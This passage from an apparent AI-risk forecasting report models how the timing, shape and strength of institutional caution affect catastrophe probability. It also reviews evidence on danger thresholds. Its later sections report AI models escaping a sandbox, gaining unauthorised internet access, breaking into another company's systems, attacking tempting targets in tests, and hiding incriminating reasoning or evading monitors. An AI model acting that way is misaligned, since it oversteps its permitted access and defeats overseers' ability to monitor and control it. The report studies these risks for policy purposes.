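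Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, argue that the climate finding is equally relevant to AI triggers, since disagreement over where a threshold lies, or whether AI has crossed it, can block joint action. They offer this as an analogy and do not test it. The laboratory evidence is less uniform than Barrett and Dannenberg's results suggest. Hurlstone, White and Newell, in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, ran a ten-round game with 750 participants in groups of five. Groups facing a threshold between 50 and 150 tokens contributed about as much as groups who knew that it was 100. Uncertainty reduced contributions only in the more demanding version, where the average threshold was 150. Even an uncertain threshold may be better than none, since *Threshold uncertainty, early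 warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that groups cooperate more with one than without.

### When the two levels move together

Correlation between the two thresholds can make the catastrophe estimate change sharply again, even when a forecaster is very unsure of both, for example with a standard deviation of 1.5 doublings for each.

| Correlation, ρ | Spread, s | Headline at μ = +1 | Headline at μ = −1 |
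|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.6 doublings | 15.3% | 26.7% |
| 0 | 2.1 doublings | 14.1% | 27.9% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 doublings | 11.6% | 30.4% |
| 0.9 | 0.7 doublings | 4.6% | 37.4% |

If the two thresholds have a correlation of 0.9, the forecaster still doesn't know whether danger begins at a horizon of one month or one year. But if it begins early, institutions will probably act early too, so the distance between the thresholds is fairly certain. Because the headline probability depends on that distance, the slope at the edge rises from 7 percentage points per doubling to almost 23.

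Correlation between the two thresholds greatly changes the headline probability only if their uncertainties are similar in size. If the trigger is known to within half a doubling and the danger threshold only to within 2.5 doublings, the trigger varies too little to offset most of the variation in the danger threshold. Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.9 then lowers the headline probability at μ = +1 only from 15.2 to 13.9 per cent.

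Visible incidents could link the two levels. If AI becomes dangerous at a lower capability than people expect, smaller accidents and attacks may also happen earlier, and alarmed governments may act sooner. Hurlstone and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of how well such warnings work. Halfway through the game, they told some groups that the threshold would average 150 tokens instead of the 100 those groups had expected. These groups then gave significantly more than groups that never received a warning, but not significantly more than groups that had faced a similarly high, uncertain threshold from the start. The warned groups had spent five rounds working towards the wrong target, and a group could contribute at most 100 tokens in the remaining five. Hurlstone and colleagues conclude that a warning may help people avoid the threshold they first expected, but may come too late for the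 nearer one.

The precision of a warning may also matter. In an earlier experiment that Hurlstone and colleagues describe, a warning that removed 70 per cent of the uncertainty about the threshold had no effect, while one that removed 90 per cent caused contributions to rise sharply. An AI incident whose meaning experts dispute might therefore do little to lower the trigger. If the danger threshold turns out to be two doublings lower than expected and incidents lower the trigger by only one, the margin between them still shrinks by one doubling.

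Developers can also define the trigger so that it moves with the danger threshold. Anterola and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind defines its cyber threshold by the additional harm a model could be expected to cause, whereas OpenAI defines its thresholds by what a model can do. A trigger based on harm should rise with the danger threshold when defences improve and fall with it when attackers find better tools, while a trigger based on capability stays the same until someone rewrites the policy.

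A harm-based trigger has two drawbacks. The first is that harm is hard to estimate. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of $500 billion a year for existing global cybercrime damage, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Errors of that size would widen σT and might cancel much of the benefit. The second is that a developer that waits for severe expected harm may set its trigger very close to the danger threshold, or even above it once the lag is included. High correlation helps when the expected margin is comfortably positive, but it leaves the headline probability highly sensitive to small errors when the margin is near zero, and makes late caution more likely when the margin is negative.

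Some of the correlation comes from the measuring scale. If a forecaster reads both thresholds off METR's scale, a systematic error in the human working times, of the kind ErnestScribbler examined, moves both equally and leaves the margin between them unchanged. The error does not cancel if a company defines its trigger as a measured horizon while the danger depends on what models can actually do.

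Capability may be hidden because a developer keeps its best model to itself, or because outsiders have yet to discover how to get much more out of a model than its tests revealed. Danger then begins earlier than expected on the scale that institutions can see, but nothing has prompted them to act earlier. If concealment also makes them complacent, they act later and the correlation becomes negative. In the table, changing the correlation from zero to −0.5 moves the headline probability by little more than a percentage point. Concealment would do most of its harm by reducing the expected margin, μ, so a forecaster who suspects it should lower μ instead of merely widening the spread.

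### Several developers

The calculations so far have covered one trigger and one response. If several developers are close to the danger threshold and any one of them could cause a catastrophe, the margin that matters is that of the last developer to respond. Suppose each of five developers has an independent 10 per cent chance of being late. The chance that all five respond in time is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, so the chance that at least one is late is 41 per cent. With r and q as before, the headline probability is 17.6 per cent, compared with 5.8 per cent for a single developer.

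A forecaster who uses a typical developer's trigger will underestimate how long it takes for every developer to have caution in force. If the levels at which five developers have caution in force vary independently with a standard deviation of 1.5 doublings, the highest is on average 1.7 doublings above the mean. At one doubling every four months, the last developer has caution in force about seven months later than the typical one.

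Assuming independence is too pessimistic in one respect, because all five developers face much the same danger threshold. If that threshold is high, all five will probably be in time. If half of the variance in each developer's margin comes from the shared threshold and half from its own trigger, the chance that at least one is late falls from 41 to 29 per cent, and the headline probability falls to 13.1 per cent. If the five margins were perfectly correlated, five developers would carry the same risk as one.

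Anterola and colleagues warn of a race to the bottom, in which a company that adopts weaker or less verifiable trigger conditions pressures the others to match it. The margins then become more correlated because the careful developers have reduced theirs. If this raised every developer's chance of being late from 10 to 35 per cent, even perfect correlation would leave the group worse off than five independent developers with moderately safe margins and a shared danger threshold. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum threshold that outsiders can audit, with companies free to be stricter. This would link the triggers and limit how late any of them could be.

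The 41 per cent figure also depends on the assumption that one late developer is enough to cause a catastrophe. Thoft-Christensen's *System Reliability* describes structures that collapse if any member fails, and others in which the remaining members can take over the load. AI might resemble the second kind if well-guarded systems could detect and contain a badly guarded one. If a catastrophe required at least two of five independent developers to be late, the chance would be about 8 per cent. Containment seems more plausible for a cyberattack that defenders can stop halfway than for a published model that anyone can copy.

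A government's response can have the same weakness as a group of developers. Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 government capabilities, such as the ability to shut down computing facilities, against a set of crisis scenarios. Some scenarios in which people lose control of AI required 12 of the 13 at once, with no substitute for any of them. If each of the 12 independently had a 95 per cent chance of being ready, the chance that all were ready would be 54 per cent. The ratings are the team's own judgements and cover a fifth of the capabilities on its list, so they are weak evidence about how many a real crisis would need. The team also judged that governments could not improvise most of the 13 during a crisis, which suggests that waiting for the trigger before preparing would cause a long lag.

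### Fat tails

The table compares the normal curve with a fat-tailed one, which gives extreme values more probability. The fat-tailed curve is Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation as the normal curve.

| Expected margin | Chance of late caution, normal | Chance of late caution, fat-tailed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 spreads | 40% | 35% |
| 1 spread | 16% | 9% |
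| 2 spreads | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| 3 spreads | 0.13% | 0.69% |
| 4 spreads | 0.003% | 0.31% |

At a margin of four spreads, late caution is about 100 times as likely under the fat-tailed curve as under the normal curve. At a modest positive margin, it is less likely under the fat-tailed curve, which must concentrate more of its weight near the mean to have the same standard deviation despite its long tails. This concentration also makes the slope at the edge about 60 per cent steeper. Fat tails therefore don't always raise the estimate or flatten the slope at the edge.

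With r at 2 per cent, the choice of curve barely affects the headline probability in the far tail. At four spreads it is 2.0 per cent with the normal curve and 2.1 per cent with the fat-tailed one, because the residual risk is much larger than the risk either curve adds. The choice matters much more if timely safeguards are assumed to reduce the risk to one in 10,000. The fat-tailed curve's 0.31 per cent chance of being late, multiplied by a q of 40 per cent, would then add about 12 times as much risk as the safeguards leave.

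Tails can also affect how bad a catastrophe is. In Perrier's model, the loss grows with the distance past the critical value, so if that distance has a fat enough tail, the losses have one too. Perrier has no data to estimate the tail. Still, any headline probability leaves out differences in severity, because it counts every catastrophe that meets the chosen definition of harm equally.

The most extreme surprise is a response that never comes. A legislature may reject the law, or a developer may abandon its trigger under commercial pressure. The lag is then infinite, so a mean and standard deviation can't describe it, and giving this case its own probability is simpler. With μ = +2 and s = 1, the headline probability is 2.9 per cent if institutions are sure to act eventually. A 10 per cent chance that they never act raises it to 6.6 per cent, and lowering the trigger would not reduce the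 risk from their never acting.

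## When does the shape of the policy response matter?

The calculations so far treat caution as switching from off to fully on at one capability level, but real institutions often tighten their rules in stages. This simplification matters little if a forecaster is very unsure where the caution trigger and the danger threshold lie, because replacing the switch with a fairly gradual response then changes the estimate less than moving the trigger by a week. The shape of the response matters much more if the forecaster knows both levels well, or if caution is incomplete or temporary.

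### What does a half-strength response mean?

Two gradual response functions are enough for a comparison with the step. A linear ramp rises evenly over a range of levels that is a doublings wide. A logistic curve is S-shaped, so it rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again:

R = 1 / (1 + e^(−(c − m)/w))

Here R is the response, c is the capability level in doublings, m is the midpoint, where the response reaches 50 per cent, and w sets how gradual the curve is. The response rises from 10 to 90 per cent over about 4.4w doublings.

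A response of 50 per cent can mean either a 50 per cent chance that full caution is in force or caution that removes half of the danger. Toxicologists face a similar choice when a pesticide kills a growing share of a population as the dose rises. *Modelling survival* (Ashauer, Albert and colleagues, 2016) describes two explanations. Each animal may have its own threshold and die on crossing it, or all the animals may share one threshold, above which each has some chance of dying at any moment. The two models often fit the data about equally well. In simulated experiments on a small freshwater crustacean, the team needed about 100 animals at each dose to get reasonably precise estimates for a model that combined both explanations, and 20 gave much poorer results. AI developers and governments have imposed serious caution only a handful of times, so forecasters will have to choose between the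 two meanings by argument rather than from data.

### A gradual response as a random trigger

Suppose a legislature will adopt a complete set of safety rules in a single vote, but nobody knows when. A forecaster might put the chance that the rules are in force at 10 per cent by the point where time horizons reach 50 hours, 50 per cent by 80 hours and 90 per cent by 130. Plotted against capability, these chances form a smooth curve because the location of the sharp trigger is unknown. The curve's midpoint is the median trigger, and its width represents extra uncertainty about T.

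That uncertainty is part of the spread, s. With a ramp, the trigger is equally likely to be anywhere within a/2 of the midpoint, and the average squared distance from the midpoint is a²/12. For a logistic curve, that average is π²w²/3. If the timing of the vote is unrelated to the forecaster's other errors, this amount is added to s². A forecaster who has already included doubts about the vote in σT would count them twice by adding it.

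In the earlier example, σT and σD are both 1.5 doublings, ρ is zero and the average net margin is +1. With a step, the headline probability is 14.1 per cent. A ramp two doublings wide adds 0.33 to an s² of 4.5, which raises the probability to about 14.3 per cent. Keeping the step but moving the median trigger up by two doublings raises it to 27.9 per cent, an increase about 60 times as large. At one doubling every four months, the ramp raises the probability by as much as delaying the trigger by about four days.

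The table repeats the comparison for a forecaster who knows the net margin to within a fifth of a doubling. The spreads in the headings exclude the width of the response.

| Response | Levels uncertain, s = 2.1 | Levels well known, s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Step | 14.1% | 2.0% |
| Ramp, 2 doublings wide | 14.3% | 3.5% |
| Ramp, 4 doublings wide | 15.0% | 11.5% |
| Logistic, same variance as the 4-doubling ramp | 14.9% | 8.7% |
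| Step, median trigger 2 doublings higher | 27.9% | 40.0% |

If the levels are uncertain, all three shapes give nearly the same answer. A ramp would have to be more than seven doublings wide, covering over two years of growth, to add as much variance as the uncertainty about the levels does.

If the levels are well known, the headline probability depends almost entirely on how far the response has risen when danger begins. Danger begins one doubling above the midpoint of the four-doubling ramp, when the ramp is three-quarters complete. That leaves a 25 per cent chance that caution comes too late, which gives a headline probability of 11.5 per cent. Using the formula for s² with a normal curve gives 9.5 per cent, which is too low, because nearly all of the uncertainty now comes from the straight-sided ramp. The forecaster should instead read the response at the danger threshold directly from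 the response curve.

Ecologists have found a similar pattern in models of predators and prey. These models need a formula for how many prey each predator kills at a given prey density, and several formulas fit field data equally well. *Structural sensitivity in the functional responses of predator-prey models* (Wyse, Martignoni and colleagues, 2022) compares three formulas whose curves look almost identical. In one standard model, the two populations stopped coexisting stably when the environment could support 5.55 units of prey under one formula, 12.09 under another and 26.36 under the third. The result depended most on how well the curves agreed near the prey density at which the two species coexist. For AI, the corresponding region is the range of capability in which danger might begin. Two response functions that agree there will give much the same headline probability, however different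 they are elsewhere.

In *No sensitivity to functional forms in the Rosenzweig-MacArthur model*, Barraquand (2022) then added strong random variation to the growth of both species in a related model. The differences between the three formulas almost disappeared, though faint differences remained when the variation was weaker. This is only an analogy for a forecaster's ignorance, because Barraquand's randomness is real variation in the environment. But the arithmetic is similar, since averaging over a wide range of conditions hides small differences between curves.

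### Two exceptions for wide ramps and small risks

A gradual response can also come from many institutions that each act abruptly at a different time. Similarly, in toxicology, a population's response to a chemical can rise steadily even if each person has their own threshold, according to *State-of-the-Science Workshop Report*.

The midpoint of such a curve can mislead when the curve describes several AI developers. If any of them could cause a catastrophe, the margin depends on the last one to act. Suppose five developers impose full caution at levels spaced evenly over two doublings. The last acts one doubling above the midpoint, so the net margin is zero rather than the average of +1, and the headline probability rises from 14.1 to 21 per cent. The same two-doubling width hardly mattered when it described uncertainty about one legislature's vote. A common deadline for all five developers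 would remove the increase of 7 percentage points, even if the midpoint stayed the same.

The other exception concerns very small probabilities. The response is certain to be complete beyond the end of a ramp, but a logistic curve never quite reaches 100 per cent. Suppose the levels are well known and the average margin is +4 doublings. The chance of late caution is practically zero with the four-doubling ramp, but about 0.2 per cent with a logistic curve of the same variance. As with fat tails, this noticeably changes the headline probability only if r is very small. When r is one in 10,000, the headline probability is about nine times as high with the logistic curve as with the ramp.

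No realistic amount of evidence about institutions could show which tail is right. *What Role for Biologically Based Dose–Response Models in Estimating Low-Dose Risk?* describes the same difficulty with chemicals, where the estimated risk at low doses depends largely on the curve that modellers assume. After 20 years of work on the problem, no biologically detailed model had been widely accepted for estimating that risk.

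### Compare responses with the same midpoint

When analysts compare gradual with sudden caution, they often move the midpoint without noticing. Suppose danger begins at 160 hours on average, and a step at 80 hours gives a headline probability of 14.1 per cent. An analyst might test gradual caution by replacing the step with a ramp that starts at 80 hours and is complete at 320. The probability rises to 21 per cent, almost entirely because the midpoint has moved from 80 hours to 160, but the analyst may mistakenly conclude that gradual caution is dangerous. The table shows results for the same ramp in three positions.

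| Ramp begins | Midpoint | Ramp is complete | Headline probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 40 hours | 80 hours | 8.9% |
| 40 hours | 80 hours | 160 hours | 14.3% |
| 80 hours | 160 hours | 320 hours | 21.0% |

Only the middle row is a fair test of shape. Someone who lined up the end of the ramp with the step would get the top row and might conclude that gradual caution is much safer. A ramp may still be preferable in practice. Its first measures can impose little burden, so a company might agree to start earlier than it would with a more burdensome step. The benefit then comes from the earlier midpoint, and a step would be about as good if the company could bring it forward by the same amount.

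Some formulas make the mistake easy because one parameter controls both shape and position. *Game-theoretic modeling of collective decision-making during epidemics* (2020) uses a single parameter for how people's perception of risk grows with the number of visible infections. At low values, the population is cautious and reacts strongly to a small outbreak, while at high values it reacts only when the disease is widespread. If the reaction is the infected share raised to a power, a power of one half produces half of the maximum reaction at 25 per cent infected, while a power of two does so at 71 per cent. Changing the power therefore changes the curve's bend and also moves its midpoint up by 1.5 doublings. A modeller who varied the power and reported that "shape matters" would mostly have been varying the trigger.

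*Optimal, near-optimal, and robust epidemic control* (Morris, Rossine and colleagues, 2020) made a fairer comparison. It modelled restrictions that could last only 28 days and were meant to keep the epidemic's peak as low as possible. One version adjusted the restrictions continuously, another kept them at a constant strength, and a third stopped all transmission for the whole period. Each started at its own best time. Without restrictions, about 30 per cent of the population would be infected at the peak. The adjustable and constant versions both reduced this to under 15 per cent, and even the total shutdown reduced it to well under 20 per cent. However, starting a week late left the peak barely lower than with no restrictions.

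An epidemic differs from AI in that infections eventually fall as people become immune, and Morris and colleagues measured a peak, not the chance of a catastrophe. But in both cases, exponential growth makes timing errors more harmful. They also found that starting strong measures late did less harm when weak measures were kept up throughout the epidemic, because infections grew more slowly. Slower growth also reduces the overshoot in the AI model.

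### When caution removes only part of the danger

The random-trigger calculation assumes that caution, once in force, is complete. If R is instead the share of danger that caution removes, the forecaster has to add up the danger that remains over time. Let h be the hazard, the rate at which unguarded systems would cause a catastrophe per month. In a short interval dt, the chance of a catastrophe is h(1 − R)dt. Multiplying together the chances of getting through every interval gives an exponential, and the probability of a catastrophe at some point is:

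P = 1 − exp(−∫h(1 − R)dt)

The integral sign, ∫, means adding up over the whole period. The formula leaves out the residual risk, r.

Suppose h is 4 per cent a month from the moment systems become dangerous. A step to full caution at that moment gives a probability of catastrophe of zero. A ramp that begins six months earlier and ends six months later has the same midpoint, but it removes only half of the danger at that moment. The remaining share falls steadily from 50 per cent to zero over the next six months. The total exposure equals 1.5 months with no caution, so the probability is 1 − exp(−0.06), or 5.8 per cent.

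"Unguarded months" make responses easy to compare because, with a constant hazard, any two responses with the same total give the same probability. The ramp is as harmful as a step that comes 1.5 months late. If the whole ramp came after danger began, only its midpoint would matter. For example, a year-long ramp that starts when danger begins has six unguarded months, as does a step six months late, and both give a probability of 21 per cent.

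Permanent gaps are much worse. If caution arrives on time but never removes more than 80 per cent of the danger, the remaining 20 per cent adds up to 24 unguarded months over ten years. The probability of catastrophe is then 1 − exp(−0.96), or about 62 per cent. The incomplete response overtakes the one-year ramp after seven and a half months.

The estimate depends heavily on what R means. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that complete caution arrives on time and a 20 per cent chance that it never arrives. The probability of catastrophe over ten years is then about 20 per cent, because the world is safe in four cases out of five. If safeguards are instead certain to be in place but stop only 80 per cent of the danger, the probability is 62 per cent. A forecaster who writes "80 per cent effective" should therefore say which they mean, since the two readings give estimates that differ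 by a factor of about three. For the one-year ramp the choice hardly matters, since reading it as a random trigger gives 5.5 per cent instead of 5.8.

The strength of a response also matters in epidemic models. *Coupled Contagion* (2021) varies how much frightened people reduce their risk by protecting themselves. About 10 per cent of the population catches the disease if the protection is perfect, and about 80 per cent if it has no effect.

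AI safeguards may remain incomplete for a long time. In Gan's paper on risk ceilings, each unit of safety knowledge reduces the hazard by a constant proportion, so the hazard can approach zero but never reach it. A developer that works at full speed and spends 5 per cent of its computing power on safety has removed nearly four-fifths of the hazard by the end of the 18-month scenario. The hazard is then 1.2 a month, compared with 5.6 without that knowledge. (A hazard can exceed 1 because it is a rate.) If it stayed at 1.2, the chance of catastrophe within one month would be about 70 per cent. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a reader learns little from "80 per cent effective" without knowing the hazard it applies to.

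Even a complete halt to development can be partial caution in this sense, because it stops the danger from building stronger models but not the danger from existing models, which stay in use. The two dangers are equal in Gan's scenario, so a pause removes half of the hazard on its first day. After that, two pauses with the same start date and length can have quite different response functions, depending on how the developer uses its computers. If it moves the capacity freed by the pause to safety research, the remaining hazard halves about every 3.7 months, and 84 per cent of the original hazard is gone after six months. If it uses all its capacity to serve customers, the remaining hazard halves about every 16 months, and 61 per cent of the original hazard is gone after six months.

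The steady hazard of 4 per cent is also a simplification. If capability kept growing while caution was in force, and the hazard doubled with each doubling of the task horizon, a response that cut the hazard by 80 per cent would be cancelled out in just over nine months. Safeguards would have to keep improving to hold the risk constant.

### Caution that does not last

A random trigger cannot model a response that later weakens, because the chance that an event has already happened never falls. The partial-caution formula can, and it shows that early success does little to make up for later neglect. Suppose the danger is 4 per cent a month, and safeguards remove all of it for the first year and 80 per cent of it for the next nine. The ten-year probability of catastrophe is 58 per cent, compared with 62 per cent if they had removed 80 per cent throughout. If an institution instead keeps perfect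 caution for eleven months of every year and drops it completely in the twelfth, the ten unguarded months give a probability of 33 per cent, even though caution was in force more than 90 per cent of the time.

Developers have already relaxed some of their strongest measures. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, described a pause in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September, after a research model gained limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. By then the company had fixed flaws, tightened network restrictions and improved its monitoring, so its caution fell from a peak to a level probably higher than before the pause.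 A model of the policy response with only a single step would have to treat this response as either lasting or ended. Over several years, the level of caution that remained matters far more than the 11-day pause.

A temporary measure can also delay a problem without solving it. In *Coupled Contagion*, a second wave of infections occurs when frightened people hide and then return to normal life. This happens only if their protection is fairly strong but imperfect, since weak protection leaves too few uninfected people to sustain a second wave. Morris and colleagues found that even well-timed temporary restrictions lead to a second peak, and they recommend a response that is "strong, early, and ideally sustained". They note that a second wave is easier to manage if hospitals use the delay to prepare. Similarly, a pause in AI development would need to produce lasting improvements, such as better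 safeguards or stronger defences, or the same hazard would return when the pause ended.

Caution may fade because people get used to the danger. *Risk-mediated transmission dynamics govern epidemic trajectories beyond physical mobility* (2026) uses a logistic response with a time lag and a maximum reduction. People in the model respond to the number of new cases relative to the total burden of the epidemic so far, which represents what they are used to. In an epidemic that grows exponentially, new cases and the total eventually grow at the same rate. The ratio then stays constant, and so does the response, however large the epidemic becomes. If people judged AI in this way, steady doublings might never make them more cautious, and looking for a midpoint would be a mistake. This is speculation from a model of disease, but it gives a reason not to assume that every response function eventually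 reaches 100 per cent.

### Which input should forecasters argue about?

Forecasters should first ask whether caution will be complete and lasting once it is in force. If they agree that it will be, they can compare the standard deviation of the response with s, their uncertainty about the levels. The standard deviation is about 0.29 times the width for a ramp and about 1.8w for a logistic curve. If it is less than half of s, the shape can change the headline probability by only about one percentage point when r is 2 per cent and q is 40 per cent, while moving the midpoint by half of s can change it by up to 7.5 points. The forecasters should then debate the trigger, the danger threshold and the lag rather than the shape. When s is 2.1 doublings, this applies to any ramp up to about 3.7 doublings wide, which is well over a year of growth.

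If the response is wider than that, or if the levels are well known, they should argue about how likely caution is to be in force near the danger threshold. They do not need to agree on the rest of the curve. If several developers could each cause a catastrophe, what matters is when the slowest one will act.

Anyone who expects caution to be partial or temporary should count unguarded months. At one doubling every four months, a step that comes two doublings late leaves systems unguarded for eight months. Safeguards that remove 80 per cent of the danger allow the same exposure over 40 months, and after that their strength matters more than the two-doubling error in the trigger. Over ten years, improving them from 80 to 95 per cent would cut the exposure from the equivalent of 24 unguarded months to six, and the probability of catastrophe from 62 to 21 per cent. Triggering the same incomplete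 safeguards earlier would not reduce that exposure.

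## How well is the danger threshold known?

The 160-hour danger threshold in the worked examples is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the real one. Forecasters infer it from experiments on parts of the problem and from the levels developers and governments have written into their rules. These levels are triggers, but the people who set them usually had some belief about where danger lies, so how much the levels differ gives a rough idea of how uncertain D is.

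### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The most direct evidence concerns biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 to have the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have the internet with language models blocked. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally stop dangerous requests. In the core sequence, participants had to grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce a virus, which together model the steps for making a virus from its genetic code. They received goals but no protocols, and had to work out which materials they needed.

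Only 5.2 per cent of the group with language models completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet group. The difference between four people and five is little evidence of whether the models helped. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the whole core sequence, the estimate was 1.3 (0.69 to 2.35).

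Subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27 per cent with language models and 12 per cent without. They badly underestimated how hard the work is. But the ratio of their two predictions, 2.25, lies just inside the interval for the core sequence, so the trial does not show that they were wrong about how much the models help.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 69 per cent of the language-model group succeeded, against 55 per cent of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. A larger share of the language-model group also reached 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. However, the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

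A real attacker would face obstacles that the trial left out, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, but might also use the models better than the trial's language-model group, 40 per cent of whom never uploaded an image for analysis. The models date from mid-2025, and GPT-5 was available only for roughly the last third of the sessions. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

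### From novice success to doublings

To place danger on the capability scale, a forecaster needs to know how much help from a model is dangerous and how quickly that help grows as models improve. The trial had no danger line and did not compare generations of models, so the table uses two possible growth rates and two possible danger lines, starting from the estimate of 1.4. The last column converts the width of the trial's interval into doublings of the task horizon.

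| Growth in help per doubling of the task horizon | Distance to twofold help | Distance to threefold help | Standard deviation from the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.9 doublings | 4.1 doublings | 1.8 doublings |
| 40% | 1.0 doubling | 2.2 doublings | 1.0 doubling |

If the two growth rates and the two danger lines are all equally likely, the average distance from the trial's models to danger is 2.3 doublings, with a standard deviation of about 1.8, slightly more than the 1.5 that earlier examples assumed for σD. The growth rates are guesses, and a forecaster with a wider range of guesses would get a larger standard deviation. The estimate covers only one route to catastrophe, and only attackers without training.

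### Anthropic's two levels for chemical and biological weapons

In 2026, Anthropic judged that its models reach its first chemical and biological level, CB-1, but not its second, CB-2. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines CB-1 as the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, a known kind of weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

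The second level concerns new kinds of weapon with consequences at least comparable to COVID-19. A model reaches this level if it can replace the scarce experts whose knowledge is now the main barrier. A team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs could then design and deploy such a weapon without recruiting one of the few hundred leading specialists.

The verdict on CB-1 need not conflict with the trial, because it also covers newer models. At three doublings a year, models from mid-2026 would be three doublings beyond those in the trial, and at either growth rate in the table they would more than double a novice's chance of success. The word "significantly" also has no numerical definition. Hong and colleagues call a 1.4-fold improvement modest, but someone worried about thousands of potential attackers could reasonably call it significant.

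The point of comparison also varies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) measures the help a model gives novices against the tools available in 2021. For CB-2, Anthropic uses a hypothetical world that has only the best AI models of 2023. The internet group in the trial had the internet of 2025 without language models. Evaluators who agree completely about what a model can do could therefore still reach different conclusions about how much it adds.

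Anthropic also revised the definition of CB-2 in May 2026, to "better track the threat model of concern". The higher weapons level it had added in March 2025 covered help to the weapons programmes of states with moderate resources. Changes like this can move the official threshold without any new evidence about models, so forecasters shouldn't treat verdicts from before and after a revision as a single series.

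### OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks

OpenAI has declared that one of its models, Astra, has passed the threshold for "Critical", its highest level for cyberattacks. A model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

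OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, stated only that the company could not rule out this level for Astra. By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra reached that level, and *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the reasons, some of which are measurements. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. In that test, Astra took control far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In sessions led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

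The verdict still required judgement. OpenAI's definition doesn't specify how many systems count as "many", and a browser and an operating system are a small sample of the world's critical systems. A perfect benchmark score is also hard to interpret, because it shows that a model's ability exceeds what the test can measure, but not by how much.

OpenAI had not put GPT-5.6 Sol at the Critical level, so by its judgments, that level lies between two successive models. If the models are 1.5 doublings apart, like the releases in an earlier example, and the level is equally likely to be anywhere between them, its standard deviation is only about 0.4 doublings. This would be a fairly precise estimate of where models meet OpenAI's definition, but catastrophe might become possible at a different level.

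Astra's public release doesn't settle that either, because D concerns unguarded systems and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a release with safeguards against misuse. The official level may also change, since OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise its framework to better reflect the capabilities of future models.

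### Loss of control and the speed of AI research

For loss of control, developers rely heavily on the speed of AI research as a warning sign. Anthropic's AI R&D threshold, the trigger described earlier, marks the point where AI progress could bring on all the other threats very quickly. A model reaches it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The threshold is also met if the company sees or expects twice the usual rate of progress in AI capabilities, plausibly because of automated research and in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

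In Anthropic's example of "twice", effective compute that normally grows ninefold in a year would have to grow about 81-fold, or two years' growth in one. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, since doubling one input does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

OpenAI sets its Critical level for self-improvement at either a superhuman AI researcher or progress at five times the 2024 rate, sustained for several months. Leaving aside the companies' different baselines, a company whose progress had tripled would have passed Anthropic's twofold threshold but not OpenAI's fivefold one. METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing at between 1.3 and 3 times its pace of a year earlier, a range that includes Anthropic's threshold but is entirely below OpenAI's.

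The gap between a twofold and a fivefold speed-up in research could be enormous when measured in task horizons. Suppose the pace of research doubles every year, and horizons double three times a year at the normal pace. The company would go from a twofold to a fivefold speed-up in about 16 months, but horizons would double about 13 times because research would be running at two to five times the normal pace. A forecaster unsure whether the threshold is twofold or fivefold would need a far larger spread for loss of control than the biology trial suggests for novices.

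Anthropic has had trouble defining even its own threshold precisely. In April 2026 it clarified that it meant the rate of progress rather than researchers' productivity. In July it decided that a steady overall pace would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. It acknowledged in the July changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". When assessing Claude Opus 4.6 against an earlier version of the threshold, Anthropic (2026) wrote that confidently ruling out that the model had met it was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

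Loss of control also depends on how AI systems tend to behave, which a capability scale doesn't measure. After OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test, OpenAI gave its models very hard cyber tasks in a simulated environment with tempting targets nearby. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56 per cent of tests, while the more capable Astra never did. But Astra was better at keeping incriminating information out of its written reasoning, and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers asked it to. So Astra seems less inclined to misbehave than Sol, but its misbehaviour might be harder to catch.

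### Official lines based on computation

Governments have used a simpler measure, the number of operations a developer uses to train a model. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compares two such thresholds. The EU AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for identifying general-purpose models with systemic risk. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, imposed requirements on companies that trained models with more than 10²⁶ operations.

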